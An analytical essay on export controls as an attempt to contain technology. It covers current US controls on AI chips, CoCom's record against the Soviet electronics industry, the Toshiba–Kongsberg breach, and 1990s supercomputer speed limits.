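# Export Controls as an Experiment in Containing a Technology Without Stopping It

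## What export controls do, and what counts as containing a technology

An export control requires a government licence to send goods, software or technical know-how to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses. Most controls concern dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, such as machine tools, computers and chips. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies ran a large system of controls against the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Since October 2022, the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the American controls on dual-use goods.

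Under an export control, firms in the controlling country go on improving and selling the technology, and most foreign customers can still buy it. Containment here means keeping a technology from particular users or uses while its development and permitted use continue. Governments have been trying to do this for more than seventy years. Whether they can, for how long, and with what drawbacks are empirical questions.

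### One shipment through the system

Suppose that in December 2026 an American company wants to send 2,000 advanced AI chips to a data centre in Malaysia. BIS put the rules for this shipment into force on 19 November. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains them in a note to its clients, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026).

The exporter first looks up the item on BIS's control list, where every entry has a code. Advanced AI chips come under 3A090. Whether a chip falls under that code depends largely on its measured performance, so a slower chip might be exported to the same destination without a licence.

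Whether an export needs a licence also depends on its destination. The November rule requires a licence to send these chips to several groups of countries, including those under a US arms embargo, such as China. It also adds Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, on the ground that they carry a risk of diversion, in which lawfully exported goods are sent on to a forbidden buyer. The Malaysian shipment therefore needs a licence, while an identical one to Germany would not need one on the basis of destination alone.

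The exporter must then consider the buyer. If an American company will be the final user of the chips in Malaysia, the new requirement may not apply, and the exporter reports the transaction instead. The exporter must also check the Entity List, a register of foreign companies, institutes and individuals who need a licence even for goods that others in the same country can buy freely. Triolo, in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, counts more than a thousand Chinese firms added to the list since 2022.

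End use alone can trigger a licence requirement, in any country. Under the November rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another embargoed country. BIS sets the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, its measure of a chip's power (operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers processed), or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sites that share work over a network count as one.

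After the Departments of Defense, State and Energy have had a chance to review the application, BIS can approve it, approve it with conditions, or refuse it. For some goods, the government says in advance how it is likely to decide. According to Triolo, it told Nvidia, AMD and Intel in April 2025 that chips it had previously let them sell to China now needed licences, with a presumption of denial.

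The obligations continue to apply to the chips after a licence is approved. If the Malaysian operator later begins renting capacity to Chinese customers above the threshold, that change of use needs a new licence. The same is true if the chips now belong to someone who had no part in the original sale. BIS can send officers to check that goods are where they should be. Still, much depends on what the exporter knew, and a dishonest buyer has every reason to hide the facts from the exporter.

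### Goods made abroad, and other governments

A control on American goods would achieve little if the target could buy the same goods from a factory in Taiwan. US law deals with this in two ways. The first is the de minimis rule, which puts a foreign product under US jurisdiction if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, usually 25 percent, or 10 percent for a few embargoed countries. BIS has removed this threshold for the data-centre control just described, so a single controlled American chip brings a foreign-made server under US jurisdiction.

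The foreign direct product rule goes further by extending US controls to goods that foreigners make using American technology, software or equipment, even if the goods contain no American parts. Every chip factory uses some American machinery, so, as Lawfare explains, every advanced AI chip became subject to US control. The rule's strength comes from a choke point, a step in the supply chain that few suppliers can perform and buyers cannot soon replace. If another country built a factory without American tools, the US would lose its legal claim over the chips made there.

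The alternative is to persuade other supplier governments to adopt controls of their own, through agreements that vary in how strictly they bind their members. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges its members to supply nuclear material and equipment to non-nuclear states only under international inspection. CoCom was looser and was never a treaty. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of its lessons in the *Texas National Security Review*, describes an informal "gentlemen's agreement" whose members met in Paris to negotiate common lists. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded CoCom in 1996, is looser still. Its 42 members keep a common list and exchange information, but each decides for itself whether to approve an export, and the arrangement names no target. Its members include Russia, which has obstructed updates to the list, but not China. The United States has therefore worked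 alone or with a few governments at a time on its China controls.

### Three aims that are easy to confuse

A government might want to stop a technology everywhere, including at home. It might instead want to deny the technology to one party, or accept that the party will have it and try only to keep that party behind. Export controls cannot stop a technology everywhere because they do not restrict domestic development. Officials often describe denying a party the technology and keeping it behind together, but these goals require different rules, and a control can achieve one while failing at the other.

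American policy towards China changed in 2022. *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies Project summit* (2022) described the old policy as a "sliding scale" that kept the United States "only a couple of generations ahead". Sullivan now wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023) described the rules issued a few weeks later as an attempt to freeze China's advanced chip production and supercomputing. An analyst interviewed by The Wire China put the cutoff for chip sales at roughly the state of the art in early 2020.

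The difference between sliding and freezing is a matter of arithmetic. Say the best chip doubles in performance every two years. If the seller's government always permits exports of chips four years old, the buyer is always behind by a factor of four. If it fixes the limit at today's best chip and never moves it, the buyer is level now, behind by a factor of four after four years, and by a factor of sixteen after eight. A frozen limit thus looks mild at first and becomes harsh with time. (Both sums assume that the buyer can neither make the chips nor get them elsewhere.)

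Officials have not always been clear about which aim they are pursuing. In *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, recorded after Sullivan had left office, the podcaster Nathan Labenz complained that defenders of the controls first spoke of denying China certain military applications, then of stopping it from building frontier AI models, and lately of the United States running ten times as many AI workers. Sullivan answered that generative AI had changed what needed protecting, but that the goal had always been a national security advantage at the frontier, and that nobody was trying to deny Chinese patients "AI doctors". He added that Chinese technology companies have such close ties to the military that a licence for civilian use alone would be unenforceable. That is a serious argument, but he plays down its consequence. If nobody can separate civilian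 from military uses, the controls deny chips to the whole country, including civilian users, whatever the intention.

### Suleyman's containment and Sullivan's yard

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now heads Microsoft AI, gives "containment" a much wider meaning. *The Coming Wave*, his 2023 book with Bhaskar on AI and synthetic biology, defines it as the ability to "monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies". This covers everything from safety engineering to treaties, and it includes the power to stop a technology altogether, which export controls lack. In *Containment for AI*, Suleyman (2024) distinguishes the idea from the Cold War doctrine of the same name, since he wants a balance between people and their tools, not between rival states. His example of success, in Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), is civil aviation,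 which strict licensing has made very safe without keeping aircraft from spreading.

Suleyman's book gives chip controls a modest role, as a way to gain time. Its first chapter holds that containing the coming technologies appears impossible, and a later one insists that it must be possible. *AI's Wave*, a review of the book by Mitcham and Fuchs, quotes its claim that the wave "can be slowed" for a while and in certain fields. Suleyman also saw the chip choke point as a way to get AI rules adopted. *U.S. should use Nvidia's powerful chips as a 'chokepoint' to force adoption* (Gordon, 2023) reports his proposal that Washington make every buyer of Nvidia chips accept at least the safety commitments that leading AI companies had made at the White House. Such a rule would attach conditions to everyone's use of the chips instead of denying them to one country.

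Suleyman was more specific in a September 2023 interview with Wiblin, *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, where he called the 2022 controls "a declaration of economic war". He thought that the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market, slowed Chinese firms by 30 to 50 percent, and that they could make up the difference by buying 50 percent more chips. That is enough if "slowed by 50 percent" means that a job takes 50 percent longer, but if it means half the speed, they would need twice as many chips. Either way, his point was that a rich buyer can make up for a weakened chip by spending more. He also predicted that China would be "flatly denied" the next generation, but Nvidia designed a further weakened chip, the H20, and sold it in China until the licence requirement of April 2025. By Triolo's account, as of late February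 2026 Washington was prepared to consider sales of the stronger H200 but had approved none.

Sullivan described the American approach as a "small yard" with a "high fence". The yard is the set of controlled goods, and the fence is the strictness of the rules around it. The image dates from the Obama administration, according to Medill on the Hill's *Sullivan reiterates de-risking instead of decoupling Chinese trade, underscores export controls* (2024). Export Compliance Daily's *National Security Adviser Explains Delay on Outbound Investment Rules* (2023) quotes him promising to restrict only technologies that "could tilt the military balance" and saying, "We are not cutting off trade." In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Brookings Institution*, Sullivan (2024) said that officials deciding what to put in the yard ask whether the technology is foundational to national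 security, where the United States has a distinct lead that rivals are trying hard to close, whether those rivals have substitutes available, and how broad a coalition would support the control.

Critics reply that the yard did not stay small. Triolo argues that Sullivan's speeches treated chips, AI, biotechnology and green technology alike as national security imperatives, which drew in whole supply chains. Sullivan's 2022 speech did call leadership in each of computing, biotechnology and clean energy "a national security imperative", although chips were his only example when he asked for the largest possible lead. Seeking the largest possible lead also conflicts with keeping the yard small. A government that wants such a lead will tend to freeze its limits, and more ordinary products cross them as the industry advances, so the yard grows without any decision to enlarge it. *Hard Then, Harder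 Now* finds that CoCom's list expanded too, for political as well as technical reasons.

### Four questions for every case

Controls on Soviet machine tools, encryption software and uranium centrifuges have little in common technically. Four questions make their records comparable:

- Did the target lag? The answer can differ for its single best product and for the quantity it can make or buy. A country may match the best foreign chip in a laboratory and still have a tenth as many.
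- Did permitted use continue? Containment as defined above fails if a control also chokes off civilian trade that it was supposed to allow.
- How long did the control last? A control can end through repeal, through smuggling, or through foreign availability, which means that the target can get a comparable item from suppliers outside the control. Some never begin. BIS issued a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips in January 2025, announced that May that it would not enforce it, and formally removed most of it in November 2026.
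- What did it cost the country imposing it? Lost sales are the obvious item. In August 2023 Nvidia put China's share of its data-centre revenue at up to 25 percent, Gordon reports, and its finance chief warned of "a permanent loss of opportunity". A New York Fed study of April 2024, which Triolo cites, found significant costs to the very firms whose technology the controls protect. Retaliation and quarrels with allies belong here as well, though they are harder to price.

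CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* describes an argument by critics of the 2022 rules that the revenue American chip designers lose goes to Chinese ones, who can then afford to catch up. If so, the loss of revenue that makes a control costly also causes it to fail.

### Why controls are poor experiments

A clean test of an export control would compare the target with a similar country that faced no control. Neither the Soviet Union nor China has had such a counterpart, so every estimate of what a control achieved depends on a guess about what would have happened without it.

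The way officials choose what to control makes the effect of controls harder to judge. Under Sullivan's tests, they pick technologies in which the United States already leads and the rival has no ready substitute. The rival is therefore behind when the controls begin, and any gap ten years later may partly be the one that made the technology attractive to control. The tests also tend to select fields where the rival is trying hardest to catch up, so fast progress afterwards is weak evidence that the controls provoked it. Triolo writes that the controls have "demonstrably accelerated" China's domestic development. They may well have, but China set up its national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the rules he blames.

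Targets also stockpile when they see controls coming. By Gordon's account, Chinese companies were buying billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips in the summer of 2023 to get ahead of new limits, and CEPA's *The US Goes All In on China Chip Controls* describes record Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment before Dutch and Japanese rules took effect. This distorts any comparison of trade before and after a control. A buyer who needs 100 machines a year might buy 200 in the year before a control and none in the year after. Imports would fall to zero, but the buyer could still install 100 machines each year. The control would take effect only when the stock ran out, and by then the target may have found another supplier.

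A country can lag for reasons other than export controls, and the effect of controls is hardest to isolate in the Soviet Union. *Hard Then, Harder Now* concludes that export controls probably mattered, but that perhaps the most important reason the Soviet Union trailed the West was that its economy could not develop civilian technology or absorb and spread what it got from abroad. A country that cannot use the machines it smuggles in will lag with or without an embargo. China absorbs foreign technology well, so a control that appeared to hold the Soviet Union back might do much less there.

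The treatment in this experiment has also changed, because the United States rewrote its limits on AI chips in October 2023 and again in April 2025. Triolo notes that no cost-benefit analysis preceded the October 2022 rules, which left no agreed way to measure their success.

The better evidence tends to be narrower. A researcher can compare the target's progress in controlled goods with its progress in similar goods it could buy freely, or look for shortages in particular factories and weapons. Sullivan claimed in 2022 that the restrictions imposed on Russia that year had forced it to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment. If that is right, it is fairly direct evidence that the controls caused a shortage. It also means Russia found a workaround, so the value of the controls depends on how much worse its weapons perform with those chips.

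## CoCom and the Soviet electronics industry, 1949 to 1994

On 1 January 1950, seven Western countries began to coordinate what they would refuse to sell to the Soviet bloc. By 1953 their Coordinating Committee, or CoCom, had fifteen members, including Canada, Japan and most of NATO's European states. Sweden and Switzerland, which also made advanced machinery, stayed outside to protect their neutrality but cooperated informally. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), written for the US Congress, describes how the system worked.

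### A committee without a treaty

CoCom's members had no legal duty to follow its decisions. West German officials told the Office that a formal organisation would probably collapse, because other members, notably France, would refuse to acknowledge it publicly. At first American aid held the group together. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was about $1.8 billion. In 1951 the United States passed the Battle Act, which threatened to end aid to any country that shipped forbidden goods. Washington never carried out the threat, and by 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid.

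CoCom members kept one list for weapons, one for nuclear materials and one for industrial goods. The industrial list caused most of the arguments because it held dual-use items such as computers, jet engines and air traffic control equipment. By one estimate, the embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. It fell to 118 by July 1958, as the Europeans pressed for more trade, and had risen to 149 by March 1976. These counts are a crude measure of how much was controlled, since one entry can cover a single machine or a whole class of computers.

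A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item could ask its government to request a one-time exception. Delegates considered the requests every week in Paris, and a single objection could block a sale. From 1967 to 1977, the annual value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million to $214 million, or about tenfold after inflation. Computers made up more than half of the 1977 total. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, by the political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno, puts the number of exceptions in the thousands per year, but the Office's counts for 1974 to 1978 range from about 840 to 1,650 per year.

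CoCom rarely refused export requests. In 1977 its members turned down 31 of 1,087, and the United States had objected in 30 of those cases. Yet American firms also made around half of all successful requests, largely because they led the world in computers, and the Europeans complained of hypocrisy. The controls may have prevented more sales than the number of refusals suggests, because companies seldom spend months applying for a licence they expect a government to deny.

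A separate embargo suggests what denial could achieve when suppliers disagreed. In November 1962 Washington persuaded NATO to ban sales of wide steel pipe for a Soviet oil pipeline. Washington had gone to NATO because it knew Britain would not agree in CoCom. West Germany made its firms cancel their contracts, but Washington could not stop Britain, Italy or Japan from selling similar pipe. According to the Office, the embargo delayed the pipeline by only a year and led the Soviet Union to expand its own pipe industry.

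### The Bucy Report and the control of know-how

In 1976 a task force of the Pentagon's Defense Science Board proposed changing what the controls covered. J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments, chaired it, and Gordon Moore of Intel sat on its panel for chips. Its report, *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology*, usually called the Bucy Report, argued that selling a product does far less harm than teaching the buyer to make it. A computer goes out of date, but a buyer who has learned to design and manufacture computers can keep making better ones, because no government can take that knowledge back.

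The task force therefore wanted strict controls on detailed design and manufacturing instructions, and on products that came with extensive training in their use or repair. It also wanted to restrict "keystone" equipment, such as the one specialised machine that completes a production line of otherwise general-purpose tools. It did not trust buyers' promises to use manufacturing equipment only for civilian work. In exchange for these restrictions, it would have lifted controls on most products without direct military significance.

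The government adopted the first half of this bargain more readily than the second. According to Lind and Mastanduno, the Pentagon went on to compile a Military Critical Technologies List covering fifteen broad areas, including software, sensors and computer networking. Such know-how serves both civilian and military production, so controls on it are hard to limit to military users. The Bucy Report had argued for controlling even commercial computers, because their wide use would improve the Soviet Union's "cultural preparedness" for advanced technology. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, Washington pressed its allies to tighten restrictions on personal computers, including models in common commercial use.

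By 1982 officials were again treating products as part of the technology to be protected. The Congressional Research Service (1982) printed a definition of weapons technology that included end products as well as know-how, critical materials and keystone equipment. The allies had resisted the move to control know-how from the start. Several told the Office of Technology Assessment that their laws let them control equipment but not know-how.

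Later evidence also cast doubt on Bucy's view of products. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) found that most Soviet requests were for hardware alone, which engineers copied or put straight into production lines. In about ten years, Soviet buyers obtained more than 2,500 pieces of Western chipmaking equipment. The paper concluded that equipment sold without know-how had long-term value to them. Bucy would have restricted the most specialised of these machines, so the finding is mainly evidence against his plan to decontrol other products.

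### What the Soviet Union obtained and how far it lagged

The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, set up Directorate T in 1963 to acquire Western technology. By the early 1980s it had about a thousand officers working on this worldwide. The West learned the details from documents passed on by an engineer inside the directorate, code-named Farewell. The documents also showed which technology Moscow wanted most, and the United States used this knowledge to secretly supply it with some sabotaged equipment and faulty designs.

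Soviet weapons designers sent requests for Western technology to the commission that ran military industry, which assigned them to the intelligence services. In a paper, the Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated the commission's yearly budget at about half a billion rubles, or $1.4 billion in purchasing power. In the early 1980s the commission issued more than 3,500 requests a year and filled roughly a third. The Office took the unfilled requests as a strong sign that export controls and counterintelligence were having an effect. They may have been, but designers who expected to receive only a third of what they requested also had good reason to request more, which would have increased the number of unfilled requests.

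Estimates of the resulting lag vary widely. Lind and Mastanduno report two from the Defense Department. The first is from Maurice Mountain, who ran the department's export control work, sat on Bucy's task force, and partly credited the controls for the American lead. The second is based on the Farewell documents and attributes the shrinking of that lead to Soviet acquisitions. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) compared computers component by component. Merton's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* cites a later CIA estimate for chips, and the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds* gives a broader one from the National Academy of Sciences.

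| Date | Source | Field | Western or US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Mountain | Electronics | 2–5 years |
| Mid-1970s | Defense Department, from Farewell | Microelectronics | 10–12 years |
| Mid-1980s | Defense Department, from Farewell | Microelectronics | 4–6 years |
| November 1984 | CIA | General-purpose computers | 3 years (internal memory) to over 10 (magnetic storage) |
| 1986 | CIA | Semiconductor industry | 8–9 years |
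| 1987 | National Academy of Sciences | Technology in general | 5–10 years |

These figures cannot all describe the same gap. Mountain's estimate for 1978 is less than half the Farewell analysis's figure for a few years earlier. The estimates may differ partly because they compare different things, since a country can make a few good chips in a laboratory long before its factories can make them in quantity.

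The Farewell figures also imply very fast Soviet progress, because cutting a lag by six years in a decade means covering sixteen years of a rival's progress in ten. The CIA's estimate for 1986 fits a slower advance that closed only two or three years of the original gap. The Defense Department was campaigning for tighter controls at the time, and a large loss of lead helped its case. The theft is well documented, but the department's figure is therefore weak evidence that it nearly closed the gap.

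### Why copying kept Zelenograd behind

The Soviet government concentrated its chip research in Zelenograd, a new town outside Moscow, and much of the work there was copying. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, most Soviet chips were copied from Western ones. Soviet engineers even worked the part number of Intel's 8080A microprocessor into the name of their version, the KR580IK80A.

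Copying has a built-in delay. Suppose engineers need five years to obtain a chip, work out its design and build a line to produce it, while the number of transistors on the best Western chip doubles every two years. When the copy appears, it has less than a fifth as many transistors as the newest Western chip. Better engineers could shorten the delay, but they could never take the lead by copying. The historian Chris Miller, whose work Lind and Mastanduno cite, argues that this strategy condemned the Soviet industry to backwardness.

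The delay was also likely to grow. To copy a chip, engineers had to trace its connections, understand how they fitted together and then master the manufacturing process. By 1985 advanced chips had hundreds of thousands of connections, and the Pentagon expected copying to take much longer and the gap to widen. Manufacturing was especially hard to copy because a stolen chip revealed little about how its maker kept the materials pure or the defects few. Bucy's chip panel had called manufacturing know-how uniquely central to the industry.

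Copying also drew engineers away from original work. In *Minding the Gap*, Cappiello (2010) traces this change in computing to a 1967 Soviet resolution that made imported computers part of the plan for expanding production. The resolution came within months of an American decision to license production lines for low-performance computers to Eastern Europe. Soviet researchers then turned from their own designs to Western models, and Soviet progress came to depend on what rival countries would sell or fail to protect. Mikhail Sulim, a former deputy minister of the radio industry, later said that of the two paths open to them, "we chose the wrong one". Cappiello argues that relaxing the controls did lasting damage because it tempted the Soviet Union to depend on Western technology.

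Soviet factories often made poor use of the Western equipment they obtained. The economist Philip Hanson found that it left the Soviet chemical industry dependent on further imports. The state judged managers on meeting production quotas, so they had little reason to risk missing one by trying new methods. Managers at one plant had British suppliers rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands and three turns counterclockwise. Xerox sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers, yet Merton cites a 1975 survey in which 85 percent of design offices still copied drawings by hand.

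Scarce machines did not always go where they were most useful. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, describe Soviet archival records of a truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Olympic committee all pursuing the same IBM computer. Soviet bodies often outbid one another for Western goods, which worsened a shortage that began with the embargo.

### The Toshiba–Kongsberg case

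In the best-known breach of CoCom's rules, Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company half owned by the electronics group Toshiba, delivered eight large milling machines to the Baltic Shipyard in Leningrad from December 1982 to 1984. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computers that controlled them. The most advanced model could move along nine axes at once, which let it cut the complex curves of a ship's propeller precisely. The suppliers kept adjusting the software until 1984.

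The sellers got their licences by lying about the goods. In Japan they described the machines as a simpler kind of lathe that CoCom did not restrict, and the trade ministry failed to notice. In Norway the paperwork referred to spare parts for a civilian plant. Lind and Mastanduno write that Toshiba Machine had turned down earlier Soviet approaches but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment. A French official later said that those machines were only "slightly above" the limits.

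Deliveries in the Toshiba Machine case began in 1982, although Merton gives that as the year the case came to light. The US government learned of the sale around the end of 1986, after an employee of a Japanese trading company reported it, and raised the matter with Tokyo in March 1987. Japanese police arrested two executives that May. In March 1988 a Tokyo court gave them suspended sentences and fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, then about $16,000, for its part in a sale worth some $17 million. Members of Congress smashed Toshiba products with hammers and called for a ban on everything the group made. The trade law that Congress passed in 1988 limited the import ban to the subsidiaries involved and barred their parent companies from US government contracts for three years.

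The sale's benefit to the Soviet navy is less certain. American officials said quieter propellers had made Soviet submarines much harder to track, and some in Congress put the damage at $30 billion. Merton points out that this sum rested mainly on the claim that the United States would have to replace its whole fleet of nuclear submarines. A Norwegian police investigation found that the Baltic Shipyard had received French machines with Kongsberg controls in 1975 and 1976, so some of the improvement may have begun before the first Toshiba machine arrived.

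The case is evidence both for and against CoCom. Soviet shipbuilders went to great trouble to buy machines they could not make well enough themselves, so the control had been denying them something valuable. But the control failed because two licensing offices believed false descriptions, and an informant exposed the sale only after almost four years, when the propellers were already in use.

### Denial or the Soviet economy?

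Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023), in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, agree with Lind and Mastanduno that the Soviet economy held the country back more than CoCom did. They note that Washington relaxed its controls in 1969 and tightened them ten years later, yet the technology gap persisted. If the controls had been the main cause, the gap should have narrowed when Washington relaxed them. This test is useful but weak, because the controls on the most advanced goods never disappeared and the KGB kept stealing what Moscow could not buy. If the Farewell figures are roughly right, the gap did narrow in the years when enforcement was poor.

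Galeev and Sastry judge instead that, for practical purposes, CoCom "worked", although they describe its enforcement as poor. Hanson, whose research supplies much of the evidence for Soviet mismanagement, thought the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities. The two sides also judge CoCom by different standards. It failed to stop the Soviet Union from becoming a dangerous military rival. But the National Academies' *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls* states that the purpose was to "prevent or delay" improvements in the bloc's forces, and by that standard a few extra years of lag would count as a success.

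Comparing Soviet industries would help separate the two explanations. The chemical industry imported large amounts of Western equipment and stayed dependent, which supports the view that absorption was the problem. But the Soviet Union had matched or passed the West in tanks and artillery by 1988, according to a Pentagon study described in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Closing Arms Technology Gap, U.S. Says*. The same planned economy produced those weapons, so central planning alone cannot explain the lag in chips. Chips improved much faster than tanks, so slow adoption did more harm, and they were also under tight controls. A better comparison would be with a civilian technology that changed as fast as chips but the Soviet Union could buy freely. If it lagged there just as badly, denial probably added little to the lag in chips.

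Factory records would be even more useful, because they could show whether the lack of a banned machine or some other problem was limiting a plant's output of working chips. If it was the machine, output would have risen sharply after it arrived. The evidence released so far is mixed. Many of the photocopiers stood idle, but engineers who copied one American memory-chip tester saved several hundred man-years of work. The Soviet commission's files on unfilled requests could also show which weapons projects stalled because they lacked a controlled part.

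The evidence so far suggests that the Soviet economy would have lagged in electronics without any embargo, and that the embargo lengthened the lag by an unknown amount, probably a few years at most. It is just as uncertain whether the delay was worth the cost. The Defense Department estimated that the denied technology would have saved the Soviet military $500 million to $1 billion a year, and that the United States would have had to spend $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion more on defence to match the gains. *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse*, a critical paper, cites a 1987 National Academy of Sciences estimate that the controls cost American exporters $9.3 billion a year. The department's figures depend on a disputed guess about how well Soviet industry would have used the technology.

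### Lessons for China, and CoCom's successor

Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons for today's controls on China. They expect the list of controlled goods to grow until it becomes hard to enforce and suppliers defect. They also expect China to get much of what it wants anyway, and allies to quarrel.

CoCom's history supports the first lesson only in part. The list grew during the Korean War, and Washington pushed for wider controls after the invasion of Afghanistan. But the number of items on the list fell by more than half between 1952 and 1958 and grew only modestly over the next two decades. Lind and Mastanduno themselves say CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when the embargo was narrow. The list seems to grow during crises, though allies who want to trade can shrink it again.

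The second lesson rests on China's greater skill at using foreign technology. Because of that skill, China gains more from each smuggled machine, but it also loses more from each machine the controls keep out, since denying a factory a machine it would have left idle achieves nothing. China's skill therefore does not show that controls on it must achieve less.

The evidence for the third lesson is strong. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States tried to stop European firms from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline by applying its own sanctions to them. Margaret Thatcher, then Britain's prime minister, said her country had been "deeply wounded by a friend", and European governments told their firms to fulfil the contracts. These countries were military allies with a common enemy, and they did at most a tenth of their trade with the Warsaw Pact. China is now the largest trading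 partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and Washington has already clashed with the Dutch government over the chip-equipment maker ASML's sales to China.

CoCom closed in 1994, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. Most members of CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, wanted to focus on states such as Iran and North Korea. A CoCom member could object to another member's sale and expect it to stop, but Wassenaar gives no member that power. So when the United States wanted to keep its limits on the speed of exported computers in the 1990s, it could not count on other suppliers to do the same.

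## Supercomputer speed limits in the 1990s

The United States controlled supercomputers with some success through most of the 1980s, mainly because there were so few of them. Only American and Japanese firms made them, and the machines were large and needed the maker's help to keep running. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, says these factors made it hard for a hostile government to buy and use one in secret. In 1984 Washington and Tokyo agreed to control about ten named models jointly. As ordinary computers grew faster, the list of names became hard to defend, and in 1991 the two governments replaced it with a limit on speed.

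### MTOPS and the four tiers

Officials measured computer speed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. An older unit counted only floating-point operations, the arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point, which scientific work relies on. MTOPS also covered other kinds of calculation and adjusted for the length of the numbers a machine processed, so they could rate a desktop and a supercomputer on one scale. A personal computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium II chip rated about 408 MTOPS, according to *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), now the Government Accountability Office.

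The MTOPS rating was theoretical because it depended mostly on the speed of the chip's clock. It left out how fast a computer fetched data from memory or passed it between processors. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a group of officials, industry representatives and academics concluded in 1997 that real performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two. The rating's advantage was that a manufacturer could calculate it without knowing what software the buyer would run.

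The 1991 limit was 195 MTOPS, and the Clinton administration raised it to 1,500 in February 1994. Computer firms wanted more. Johnston cites an estimate by the Council on Competitiveness, a pro-trade group, that the remaining controls cost American companies $640 million in sales. In January 1996 the administration sorted the world into four tiers. (The AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 would later use three for AI chips.)

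| Tier | Countries in 1996 | Fastest computer a firm could export without a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including Western Europe, Japan and Canada | No limit |
| 2 | 106, including Latin America, South Korea and Poland | 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military buyers and weapons programmes |
| 4 | 7, including Iran, Iraq and North Korea | Virtual embargo |

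Exporters now had to decide for themselves whether a buyer in tier 3 was civilian or military. The Commerce Department approved 395 licences in fiscal year 1995 but 42 in 1997, while exports of high-performance computers rose from 815 to 3,330 between 1996 and 1997. Most of the machines went to tier 1, but by September 1997 firms had also sold 77 to China and 19 to India, all without individual licences.

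### The Stanford study

Officials took the figures for the tiers largely from *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study that the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned from Stanford University. According to the study, a control on computers makes sense only if some important military problem requires a fast computer, an adversary has the skill to use one for it, and the computers have features that let governments control them.

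The study used these conditions to set a range of possible limits. The lower bound was the speed below which control was hopeless. It was based on the computers that potential adversaries could build themselves and on the factors that make a machine hard to track, such as small size, large sales, many resellers and easy upgrades. The study allowed up to two years for a new model to spread through the market. In mid-1995 the lower bound was 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. The study projected that it would reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

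The least demanding military uses above the lower bound set the top of the range. These were identified through interviews with people who ran military programs and a Pentagon database of about 700 such programs. A group of research and development tasks began at around 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of operational uses, including battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, began at around 10,000. The government could then set its limit near the bottom of the range if it wanted to be cautious, or near the top if it did not.

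By the study's forecasts, this method would not protect anything for long. The lower bound would pass 7,000 MTOPS within about two years, and the government would lose control of computers fast enough for the first group of tasks. It could raise the limit to 10,000, but the lower bound would pass that level too before 2000. The method could supply a new limit for as long as anyone had a military use for a faster computer, but it did not measure how much security each new limit still protected. According to the study, most military uses would probably be possible on uncontrollable computers by the end of the decade, if they were not already. The study also states that it "only minimally considered" clusters of networked computers, which turned out to be the control's main weakness.

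### GAO's objections and the reply

GAO found two large gaps in the study. First, the study called computers below its lower bound uncontrollable without estimating the cost of controlling them, and its test for when a model becomes too common to track was loose, ranging from 200 units to several thousand. Second, it did not assess what China, Russia or any other country could do with the computers, although the government had asked for that assessment.

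Officials could not fully explain why they had set the limit for military buyers at 2,000 MTOPS when, according to the study, computers below 4,000 could not be controlled. But GAO's survey of foreign suppliers suggested that a limit of 2,000 could still work. Only three companies, all Japanese, competed with American firms worldwide. GAO put the best confirmed Chinese machines at about 2,500 MTOPS and Indian ones at about 2,000, and concluded that tier 3 countries could not readily buy anything faster from foreign sources without restrictions.

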